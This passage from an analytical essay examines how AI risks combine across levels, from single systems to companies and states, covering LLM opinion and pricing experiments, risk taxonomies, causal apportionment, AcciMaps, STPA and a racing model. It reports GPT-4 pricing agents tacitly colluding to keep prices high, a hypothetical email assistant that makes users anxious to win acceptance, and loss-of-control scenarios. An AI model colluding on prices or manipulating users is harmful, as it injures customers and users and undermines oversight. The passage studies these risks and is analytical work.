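In an evenly divided group, an agent with the weak leaning would choose A 60 per cent of the time, and one with the strong leaning would choose it 83 per cent of the time. A test of individuals would find that both kinds favour A, yet the group with the weak leaning stays with B while the group with the strong leaning abandons it. For this value of *β*, the dividing line is a leaning of about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested such predictions by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents against their own leaning. The predicted line separated the groups that stayed against their leaning from those that recovered.

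An individual leaning thus carries over to the group, whatever the starting point, if it is strong enough compared with the pull of the majority. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels. But for more than 60 per cent of that model's opinion pairs, the leaning was too weak to ensure this, and the group's initial opinions could trap it. De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned", which here means only that it holds an opinion its members would otherwise tend to reject. The agents saw one another's opinions without any reasons, so groups that argue might behave differently.

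### High prices without an agreement

In a market, the danger is that agents cooperate too well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

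In the simplest version, each unit cost $1 to make. The researchers' demand formula implies that competing firms would each charge about $1.47 and earn $22 a round, while a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $34 a round from each. If both firms charge $1.92, one of them can cut its price to $1.60 and earn $41 for a round, leaving its rival with $17. But a firm that expects its rival to retaliate may decide not to cut its price.

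The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' study consistently set prices above the competitive level, and a seemingly harmless change in their instructions affected how high those prices were. To test whether the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, the researchers replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, and it set higher prices. They had chosen GPT-4 because it performed best as a monopolist, so testing an agent alone would have shown only that it was good at setting prices. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

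Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that this cooperation breaks down easily. Their "patient" agents maximised profit over a long period, and their "short-sighted" ones cared mainly about immediate profit:

| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
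| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A patient agent can therefore be part of a market with high or nearly competitive prices, depending on the number and type of its rivals. Differences between rivals did not always help customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level.

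Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how a company connects them to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves if they set a price every round and saw their rival's past prices. Agents that made a new plan only every 25 rounds, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to examine how an agent is connected to the market as well as the model and its instructions.

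### From simulated groups to firms and states

These experiments supply several counterexamples to the claim that a group of safe agents is always safe. They do not show how often such groups fail in ordinary use, because Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately set goals that no program could meet all at once, and Paliskara and colleagues made sure there were not enough resources for everyone.

There is less evidence from real markets. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies began using language models to set prices too recently to generate much public data. They cite a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that older pricing software raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that the effect depends on the group. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that firms using AI for pricing increased their markups faster than others,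 but this could happen without collusion if the software were better at judging what customers will pay.

A team of nine copies of one model is also a poor stand-in for a company. Employees differ from one another, can resign or talk to a journalist, and may go to prison for what they do at work. Some of these differences could make a company safer than the simulated team, while other differences, such as personal ambition, could make it more dangerous.

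None of these experiments simulated states or a race between AI developers. The best remedy for the sepsis teams was to give one member authority over the rest. Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups of agents that form on their own may have no such leader, and states under anarchy have none either. Unlike the simulated agents, states can negotiate treaties, but a treaty needs the consent of the states it binds.

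Even a result that did carry over might be good in one setting and harmful in the other. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a fifth seller brought prices close to the competitive level, which is good for customers. A fifth company in a race to build powerful AI might also make competition fiercer, but the companies would then probably do less safety testing.

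## Whether AI risk categories inherit Singer's problem

Singer's problem arises when someone combines claims about different units without a rule that connects them. An engineer who tests one AI agent and declares a whole team of them safe has this problem. It is less obvious that a policymaker who lists AI risks under "accident", "misuse" and "structural" has it too, since a list of names makes no claims. Still, one can build an argument for this from Singer's article and the AI risk literature:

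1. Writers define the categories of AI risk at different levels.
2. One harm can belong to several categories.
3. Nobody can add claims made under different categories without first translating one into the terms of another.
4. Therefore, anyone who uses the categories to explain, rank or total AI risks faces Singer's problem.

Premise 2 is easy to defend, but premises 1 and 3 are too strong as they stand.

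### Intentions, tools and companies

One objection to premise 1 is that an intention is not a level. Calling a harm "misuse" conveys that somebody meant it, but that somebody could be a person, a company or a government. Unintended harms can come from all of them too:

| Who acts | A harm that somebody intends | A harm that nobody intends |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A fraudster fakes a relative's voice. | A patient follows a chatbot's bad advice. |
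| A company | A firm sells software for spying on dissidents. | A firm releases a system after too few tests. |
| A state | A government spreads fake news before a rival's election. | An army's AI system mistakes an airliner for a bomber. |
| Several states | Allies carry out a joint cyberattack. | Rivals rush untested weapons into service. |

The objection is correct, and premise 1 needs rewording. "Accident" and "misuse" do not refer to any level. "Structural" comes closer because, by definition, changing one actor would not remove a structural risk. A list with all three categories therefore classifies two of them by what somebody intended and the third by how many actors matter.

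The rest of the argument requires only the weaker premise that people use the categories to make claims about different units. Someone worried about accidents might say that a certain model rarely gives dangerous advice, which is a claim about one system. Someone worried about structural risk might say that competition is making AI less safe, which is a claim about relations among companies.

AI systems also seem to fit badly into any scheme of levels, because they can be both tools and actors. In Google DeepMind's example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal, the criminal carries out the system's plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scheme that deals with this by recording agency separately, as a human, an AI system, the two together, many agents, or none.

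Many things are both tools and actors. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force was an instrument of Kennedy's policy and also an organisation whose old plan helped to shape that policy. Allison could treat it as either, depending on which question he was answering. Similarly, someone investigating a cyberattack can treat the AI system as a tool when asking why the attacker chose a particular bank, or treat the system's behaviour as the thing to explain when asking why it did not refuse to help.

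Companies have no clear place in Singer's scheme either. A large AI developer obeys the laws of one country, sells to customers in many others and may affect the balance of power between states, so it is partly inside a state and partly outside. Singer compared only states and the international system, but he did not think these levels were permanent. He listed "extra-national associations" among the subjects that existing textbooks covered, and he thought new kinds of institution might appear and the state might even disappear as a significant actor.

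The objection about companies shows that AI risk lacks the neat hierarchy that Singer's two levels suggest. But the problem remains, because it arises whenever there are two units, such as a bakery and the bread market, and no rule for getting from claims about one to claims about the other.

### One harm under several headings

Premise 2 is hard to deny after the crash in Tempe, which involved a software mistake, an inattentive operator and a badly managed company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also allows that misuse can make misalignment possible, or that pressures on a whole system can make individual failures worse.

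Readers can't work out a total across two overlapping categories unless they know how much the categories overlap. A defender could reply that nobody is likely to be misled, since many authors warn that their categories overlap, but readers can't learn the size of the overlap from that warning alone.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge the 24 kinds of risk in Slattery and colleagues' domain taxonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the estimates for the five risks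 with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

These entries concern different units. Dangerous capabilities are properties of an AI system, competition is a relation among developers or states, and centralisation of power is a change in a whole society. The entries also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as designing weapons, that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both.

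If the estimates are taken at face value, the chance of at least one catastrophe from these five risks could be from 21.5 to 89.9 per cent, depending on how the risks are related. It is 89.9 per cent, the sum of the five figures, if no two of the catastrophes ever occur together. It is 63 per cent if they are independent, and 21.5 per cent if the other four never occur without a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

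Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about combinations of risks. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but warned in a footnote that this does not mean the experts thought at least one catastrophe was highly likely. They also acknowledged that their taxonomy required separate labels for risks that overlap or interact, such as disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions.

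Health statistics have a similar weakness. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease, a set of worldwide estimates of the causes of ill health, for assigning each health loss a single "proximal" cause. The practice grew out of the need to record one cause of death for each patient. It makes the causes look independent, as if removing one would reduce ill health by exactly the amount attributed to it.

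Slattery and colleagues put each AI risk in only one group, and their counts are a reasonable guide to what researchers have written about. But neither these counts nor any other list that puts each harm under one heading indicates how much harm a remedy would prevent.

### Several causes of one harm

Premise 3 is false if causes at different levels explain the same harm. An analyst can then put all the causes into one model, as Oneal and Russett did when they predicted the same disputes from how democratic each pair of states was and how democratic the whole system was.

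Suppose that a company runs an AI system that decides which callers need an ambulance. The system may have a technical flaw that makes it miss an unusual symptom. The company may also be under commercial pressure, and so employ too few nurses to check the system's decisions. With invented numbers, the chance that a wrong decision kills someone in a given year is:

| | No commercial pressure | Commercial pressure |
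|---|---|---|
| No technical flaw | 0% | 1% |
| Technical flaw | 1% | 10% |

The flaw alone is seldom fatal because a nurse usually notices the error. Pressure alone is seldom fatal because the system makes few errors for a nurse to notice. If *F* is 1 when the flaw is present and 0 when it is absent, and *P* does the same for pressure, a single formula covers all four cases:

risk in per cent = *F* + *P* + 8*FP*

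The flaw is in a machine and the pressure comes from a market, but both cause the same deaths, so no translation between levels is needed. The 8 is the extra risk from having both together.

The 10 per cent risk is hard to divide between the two causes. Fixing the flaw would lower the risk from 10 to 1 per cent, so one could attribute nine tenths of it to the flaw. Relieving the pressure would lower it by the same amount, so one could also attribute nine tenths to the pressure. These shares add up to 180 per cent. Yet a company that did both would lower the risk by only 10 percentage points, because once it had removed either cause, removing the other would lower the risk by just one more point.

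Both shares are calculated correctly. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an example from epidemiology with 35 cases of disease in a hypothetical group exposed to tobacco smoke and asbestos. Without smoking, 30 of the cases would not have occurred, and without asbestos, 25 would not have. The two figures add up to more than 35 because both include the 21 people who became ill only because of the combination.

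Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a 1970s paper in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40 per cent of cancer to people's work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancers, leaving far less than 40 per cent for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because several causes can share responsibility for the same case, so the sum of their shares has no upper limit. It would be equally fallacious to argue that if misuse accounts for 60 per cent of AI risk and misalignment for 30, no more than 10 per cent can be structural.

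### Bricklayers and chickens

The geneticist Richard Lewontin had made a more general case against such shares in a 1974 article, later reprinted. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006) separated two tasks that people often confuse: finding out which of two alternative causes was at work, and analysing causes that worked together.

In Lewontin's example, two workers build a wall. When both lay bricks, counting each worker's bricks is a fair way to compare what they did. When one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would tell us nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin thought the quarrel over nature and nurture came from treating genes and environment as alternatives when every organism needs both.

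Accident and misuse are sometimes real alternatives. When customers' records appear online, investigators may be able to establish whether a thief took them or a programming error exposed them. Structural causes, however, usually work together with other causes. In the ambulance example, commercial pressure led to deaths only in combination with a wrong decision by the machine, so asking whether a death was "structural or technical" wrongly treats two joint causes as alternatives.

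Lewontin allowed an exception for causes whose effects add up. If the flaw and the pressure together produced a risk of 2 per cent instead of 10, removing either would lower the risk by one percentage point, and each would account for exactly half of it. But an analyst has to show that the effects add up. Lewontin complained that researchers often assumed this because it was convenient, or because they had checked only a narrow range of conditions.

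The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the question in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), comparing the growth of a plant with the motion of a particle under gravity and an electrical force. A physicist can work out each force separately and add them, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed, but nobody can work out how tall a plant would grow from its genes without an environment. One can still ask what difference more fertiliser would make, just as the ambulance company can ask what difference more nurses would make.

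Even that difference depends on the circumstances. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken whose legs turn yellow if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several breeds and feeds them all yellow corn will think yellow legs are genetic, because only one breed has them. A farmer who keeps only that breed, and gives some birds yellow corn and others white, will think the cause is diet.

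Two regulators could disagree about the ambulance system in the same way. Suppose one inspects only companies under commercial pressure, some with the flawed system and some without. It finds that deaths are ten times as likely at those with the flaw, so it blames the technology. The other inspects only companies that bought the flawed system and finds that deaths are ten times as likely at those under commercial pressure, so it blames the market. Both findings are correct for the companies inspected, but neither measures how "technical" or "structural" the risk is in general.

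### A fair split that depends on the list

Some methods make the shares add up to 100 per cent. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the best known one in 1953 for dividing the gains when several players cooperate. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Whichever cause comes first adds 1 point and the other adds 9, so the flaw and the pressure each get an average of 5 points, for a total of 10.

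Nothing in the ambulance system makes the two orders equally important, though treating them that way is a sensible way to split a bill. The split also depends on how finely someone divides the causes. Suppose that the commercial pressure exists only when a rival is about to launch a similar service and the company's managers earn bonuses for cutting costs. If an analyst lists these as two causes, the risks stay the same, but Shapley's method now gives about 3.7 points to the flaw and 3.2 to each of the others. This raises the share of commercial pressure from 5 points to 6.3.

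A taxonomy with many structural entries and few technical ones could make AI risk look mostly structural simply because of that imbalance. Shapley's method may still be useful when people have to agree on a division, for example when two insurers share the cost of a claim. The insurers need a rule they both accept, and they can choose one without learning anything about how the death happened.

### Harms to different things

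A wrong output, a company's failure to run a service safely and a society's loss of control over its emergency services are different harms. Singer's problem applies fully when an analyst moves from one to another, because the analyst is then explaining a different thing.

Suppose ten cities each use an AI system to dispatch ambulances, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the systems are different and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If the cities use copies of one system that always fail together, the chance is 1 per cent, and all ten cities can expect to lose the service three or four times a year.

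An inspector who visited one city at a time would find the same risk in both cases. Moving from a claim about one city to a claim about the country is a translation in Singer's sense. It requires knowing how the breakdowns are connected, and no amount of testing in a single city can replace that knowledge.

Improvements for one unit may even make matters worse for another. If the system becomes more reliable, cities may dismiss the staff who could manage without it, which would make the remaining breakdowns harder to survive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mentions stories in which competent and well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they have no other way to stay competitive. In such a story, humanity could lose control over its future even if every system passed its tests.

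The phrase "loss of control" is applied to both AI systems and societies, which makes the change of subject easy to miss. For one AI system, it may mean that the operator cannot switch it off. For a society, it may mean that every system has a working switch but nobody can accept the consequences of using it. This resembles Ray's point that "democracy" and "peace" are different variables for a state and for the international system, despite sharing labels. Evidence that operators rarely lose control of their systems would not show that societies rarely lose control in the second sense.

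A common scale does not fully solve the problem. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate every risk from negligible to catastrophic, with descriptions for ten areas of harm that included deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. This allows comparisons between a faulty product and a collapse of democracy, but only by converting one kind of harm into another. The scale does not explain how faulty products might contribute to a collapse.

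The conversion is also rough, as the researchers admit. Permanent authoritarian rule and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, though they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. After pilot tests, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

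Governments can still use a ranking on such a scale to learn what experts worry about, if they don't read too much into the order. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. If the researchers had split this category into two entries, neither could have had a higher chance of catastrophe than the combined entry, and both might have ranked lower. The order also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity.

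### When labels are enough

The most general reply to this argument is that the categories are labels, not theories, so they do not have to explain anything. This is a good defence of a taxonomy that people use only to sort risks, but it is difficult to keep causal claims out of the labels.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, summarises Slattery and colleagues' work as sorting risks "by cause (human or AI)". Slattery and colleagues had deliberately replaced "cause" with "entity", but the slip is understandable because they called the whole scheme a causal taxonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility" and says this division was chosen "for explanatory purposes". That may only mean that the division makes the subject easier to present, but a reader who is told that AI systems bear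 primary responsibility for one group of risks may well stop looking for the companies' part in them.

Mixed categories do no harm in a checklist. Before the ambulance company starts its service, it could ask whether anyone might misuse the system, whether the system might fail, and whether managers might cut corners because of competition. Somebody may die if the company overlooks the shortage of nurses, so wasting a few minutes by considering it under two questions is better than missing it.

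The categories are also useful for assigning tasks. Security staff can look for attackers while engineers look for flaws and a regulator examines the companies' incentives. Their tasks may overlap, because responsibilities do not have to add up to 100 per cent. The experts in the Delphi study rated both developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible for most risks. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a responsibility shared by many can end up held by no one. A company can guard against that by naming one person who must act, whatever the risk's category.

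Budgets, however, should also depend on what each remedy costs. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to spend in proportion to the harm they expect from each risk. In the ambulance example, the flaw and the pressure each account for nine points, so a company that followed this advice would spend equally on both. But suppose fixing the flaw costs $10,000 and hiring enough nurses costs $1 million a year. The company should fix the flaw first, then decide whether removing the last percentage point of risk is worth the cost of the nurses.

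The question "what share of AI risk is structural?" is the hardest to defend. Clarke had already concluded that it makes no sense if structure is a way of looking at any risk, and Rothman and Greenland's discussion of cancer shows that it can lack a meaningful answer even if structure is a kind of cause. Many reports in 1960 attributed as much as 90 per cent of cancer to the environment. Rothman and Greenland reply that the true figure is 100 per cent, because "environment" covers everything that is not genetic and every case needs some non-genetic cause; by the same reasoning, 100 per cent of cancer is also genetic.

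"Incentives" may be nearly as broad as "environment", since somebody had a reason to build and use every AI system that has done harm. On that reading, all AI risk is structural. All of it is also technical, because each harm depended on something an AI system could do. Clarke instead asked how much changing the incentives would reduce a given risk. For the ambulance service, relieving the commercial pressure would reduce the risk by nine percentage points if the flaw is still there, and by one point if the engineers have already fixed it.

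## Ways to combine levels without mixing them

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system and a third joins them. To work out how much more dangerous the race has become, an analyst has to connect what each company does to what may happen to everyone else. Calling the race a "structural risk" doesn't make that connection. Researchers have developed several tools that might help: forms with a separate field for each feature of a risk, decision trees, maps of causes, and mathematical models. A form is easy to fill in and assumes little about how companies behave, while a mathematical model can estimate how much danger the third company adds but has to assume much more.

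### Separate fields for cause, actor and harm

Many labels for AI risks combine an actor, a cause and a harm. An analyst can pull these apart by giving each its own field, much as a hospital form has separate boxes for symptoms and diagnosis. Slattery and colleagues took a step in this direction with their paired taxonomies. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin goes further and describes each risk in seven fields:

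| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | The AI system succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both |
| Polarity | One agent, or several that interact |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes, or one with feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | The harm stays with those involved, or spreads to outsiders |
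| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Chin codes six catastrophic risks this way. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, is intentional and comes from a single human agent. Geopolitical risk, such as a war brought on by a race for AI, is unintentional, non-linear and second-order. Chin also links the entries to remedies, such as identity checks on customers for intentional harm. A policymaker can therefore look for remedies without first deciding whether to classify a risk as misuse or structural.

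None of the seven fields is a level of analysis. Polarity comes closest, but a single agent could be a person or a government, and several interacting agents could be chatbots or states. An analyst would have to add a field for the level of the cause and give each cause its own row. Imagine that an army's AI system shoots down an airliner after the army cut short its tests to keep up with a rival. The record might look like this:

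| Cause | Who or what acted | Level of the cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system mistook the airliner for a bomber. | An AI system | A single system | The passengers' deaths |
| The army cut short its tests. | Senior officers | An organisation | The passengers' deaths |
| Each country feared that the other would deploy its weapon first. | Two governments | The international system | The passengers' deaths |

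The last column is the same in every row, so readers can tell that the table lists several causes of one harm and won't count them as three separate risks.

Each extra field gives coders another chance to disagree. If two people agree on any one field 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). Even a single coder can be inconsistent. In the discussion of gradual loss of control, Chin codes competency and order as "variable", but the summary table has "competent" and "first-order". Chin also codes the reach of a biological attack as "internalized", which is defined as harm that mostly stays with those directly involved, although a released virus would kill many people who had nothing to do with the attack.

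The fields also don't show how one cause leads to another, so Chin adds a pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, AI systems with general abilities are the hazard, the displacement of human workers is the event, and people's loss of autonomy is the consequence. Each pathway covers one scenario and has no probabilities. Chin's pathway for geopolitical risk runs from a race to international tension to war, but an analyst couldn't use it to estimate how much a third competitor would raise the chance of war.

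The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar separation. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* has separate lists for what AI might damage (such as public health or fundamental rights), features of a risk (such as how quickly it could materialise) and sources of risk. It also specifies four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

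Risks and their sources are mostly kept separate. "Discriminatory bias" in a model is a source, while damage to people's right to non-discrimination is a risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues had criticised other catalogues for listing the two side by side. The definition of loss of control mentions misalignment, which is also a listed source, but only as something from which the risk "may emerge".

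The code is weaker on levels. Nearly all of its 37 sources are features of a model or of the way people release and use it, and none is competition between developers. A developer could add competition, because the list is open-ended, but each one has to assess only the systemic risks "stemming from the model". If a third company joined the race, all three could assess their own models properly and nobody would have to assess the race. The assessments are also a lot of work, and the experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do them.

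### A tree with one answer for each harm

A form can hold several answers at once, whereas a decision tree leads to just one. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a tree for harms that AI does to a whole society. An analyst works down the questions and stops at the first "no":

| Question | Category if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Was one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
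| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If the answer to every question is "yes", the harm is "state weaponization".

Critch and Russell illustrate most of the categories with stories. In one, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet. The company never expected the collection to affect society, so the harm is "bigger than expected". In another, a company's email assistant learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending others. A large part of the population grows anxious and distrustful. The company wanted a big impact and foresaw no danger, so the harm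 is "worse than expected".

Critch and Russell's tree is quick to use and gives every harm exactly one place, so an analyst can count harms without counting any twice. They borrowed the idea from safety engineers, who use similar trees to check that they have covered every possible failure. They admit that a taxonomy can cover everything and still not be useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but be useless.

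The tree classifies cases at one level, as harms to society, but its questions span several levels. The first is about relations among creators, the next three are about what the creators expected or wanted, and the last is about what kind of organisation they belong to. Causes at different levels can produce the same harm, so this is not a mistake in itself, but it makes the order of the questions matter. Once an analyst decides that no unified group created the technology, nobody's intentions can affect the classification.

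Suppose two countries' automated weapons turn a border clash into a war, with each side's weapons doing what its generals wanted. If "the AI" means the weapons of both sides, no unified group created the AI, and the war belongs under diffusion of responsibility. If it means one side's weapons, the war belongs under state weaponization. The analyst has to choose a unit of analysis before answering the tree's first question, and the tree has no rule for choosing one.

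It is also unclear how to classify misuse by someone other than the creators. A company might release a tool for designing drugs, knowing that terrorists could use it to make poisons and taking great care to stop them. If the terrorists succeed anyway, the questions lead to "willful indifference", because the company foresaw a substantial risk and intended no harm. Critch and Russell probably did not want that result, since their discussion of criminal weaponization includes delivery drones converted to carry explosives. An analyst could classify the drone case as criminal weaponization by treating whoever converted the drones as their creator.

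The main drawback of assigning each harm to a single category is that it hides causes that work together. If a company knows its product is dangerous but releases it because a rival is about to release one, the harm is classified as "willful indifference" and the rival is left out. The category would stay the same even if a third company added greatly to the pressure.

Critch and Russell wrote that safety requires analysing risks "at many scales of organization simultaneously", and one of their stories does this. Managers start using software that automates most of their own work. Companies that automate fully can sell more cheaply, so those that keep human workers fail or automate too. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and eventually they use up farmland and drinking water that people need to survive. The story connects a manager's choice to a company's survival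 and then to humanity's loss of control, but they classify it as diffusion of responsibility, which means only that no one group was accountable.

### Maps of causes

In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed the AcciMap, a diagram that shows the connections between levels. Each level has its own row, with government at the top and the physical work at the bottom, and arrows lead from decisions to their consequences. Rasmussen's example was an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir.

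Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, drew an AcciMap of the Uber crash in Tempe. They listed 19 actors that could have influenced the crash and placed them on eight levels, from international bodies down to equipment. They then added 39 decisions, actions and events, some of them far removed from the car. Uber had planned to test in California, but the state's regulators revoked its cars' registrations when Uber refused to apply for a permit. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test there instead.

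Anyone can draw a smaller map from the facts now available. The analyst first fixes the outcome, which here is that a test car killed Elaine Herzberg. "Self-driving cars are dangerous" would be a different outcome and would need a different map. The analyst then lists who could have affected the outcome, places each of them on a level, and writes down what they did or failed to do. An arrow should connect two events only if there is some reason to think that changing the earlier one would have changed the later one. Some of the arrows would be:

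| Earlier event | Later event | Evidence for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| State: Arizona required no permit for tests with an operator in the car. | Company: Uber tested in Tempe without an outside safety review. | Uber moved its tests after the dispute over permits in California. |
| Company: Uber cut the crew of each car from two to one. | Operator: Nobody else in the car was watching the road. | This follows directly from the cut. |
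| Supervisors: They rarely checked recordings of operators. | Operator: She watched a programme on her phone. | Regular checks might have deterred her, but nobody can be sure. |
| Engineers: They had the Volvo's own emergency brakes switch off. | Car: It did not brake before the impact. | In Volvo's simulations, these brakes prevented most of the collisions. |
| Operator: She watched a programme on her phone. | Operator: She reacted too late. | The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had time to react. |
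| Market: Uber's rivals were also developing self-driving cars. | Engineers: They had the Volvo's own emergency brakes switch off. | Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested this in 2019, but the final report supports only technical reasons. |

The analyst could draw the last arrow as a dotted line. If it were removed, the rest of the map would stay the same, whereas someone who had classified the whole crash as "structural risk" because of competition would have to start again. The analyst also doesn't have to choose between blaming the operator and blaming the company, since each has its own row and the arrows connect them.

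The final step is to look for remedies at each level. Stanton and colleagues listed 21, from international standards for road tests to a rule that operators put their phones in the glovebox.

A map can contain factual errors, and a neat diagram can give them more authority than they would have in a paragraph. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no street lighting and recommended better lighting as a remedy, but the NTSB reports that street lights illuminated the road. They also wrote that the car had eventually identified the pedestrian, which the final report contradicts. They had worked from a short preliminary report and news websites.

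Two analysts may also draw different maps of the same crash, because the method has no fixed list of causes. Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods of analysing accidents and rated AcciMap the best, but found little evidence that most of the methods were reliable or valid. AcciMaps also take a lot of time. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, so Stanton and colleagues thought investigators could map only crashes that kill several people and kinds of crash that keep happening.

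The map's arrows show the direction of each influence but not its size, so the map can't show how many deaths a permit rule in Arizona would have prevented, or how much a third competitor would have added to the pressure on Uber's engineers.

### Control and feedback

In 2004, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of a system controls the one below it through instructions or limits, and needs feedback on whether they are working. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses this approach to map AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers.

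Uber's supervisors in Tempe seldom used the feedback available from the cars' cameras, and Arizona's government collected none from the company. The same fault, a controller without feedback, occurred at two levels. Singer thought his discipline needed a common frame of reference. STAMP provides one for accidents, because "control" and "feedback" mean much the same whether a supervisor is controlling an operator or a state is controlling a company.

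Analysts can also use the approach before anything has gone wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on STAMP, has four steps. For a self-driving test car, they might go like this:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. A car that moves towards a pedestrian while nobody watches the road could kill someone.
2. Draw who controls what. The software steers the car, the operator can overrule the software, and supervisors oversee the operator.
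3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. The operator might take over too late.
4. Work out how that could happen. The operator might be alone, bored and confident that no supervisor will check.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to the most capable AI models and finds that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The paper also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used the method to find defects. Fixing those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

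The first step, listing the losses, is harder for AI than for most machines. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot that flatters its users is unsafe, and an analyst who leaves flattery off the list will not look for its causes.

STPA also works best when somebody is in charge. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to find ways people could lose control of an AI system. They point out that this can happen even if every component does what its designers intended. But they limited their work to a simple arrangement of controller and controlled system, and left systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work.

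No single actor controls a race between companies in different countries, just as none controls the international system under anarchy. An analyst could mark this gap by drawing an empty box above the companies and labelling it "nobody", which might support the case for a treaty or a regulator. But the analyst would still need to explain how each company responds to its rivals, because companies in a race affect one another without giving instructions.

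### Deriving the risk of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives such an account in a mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

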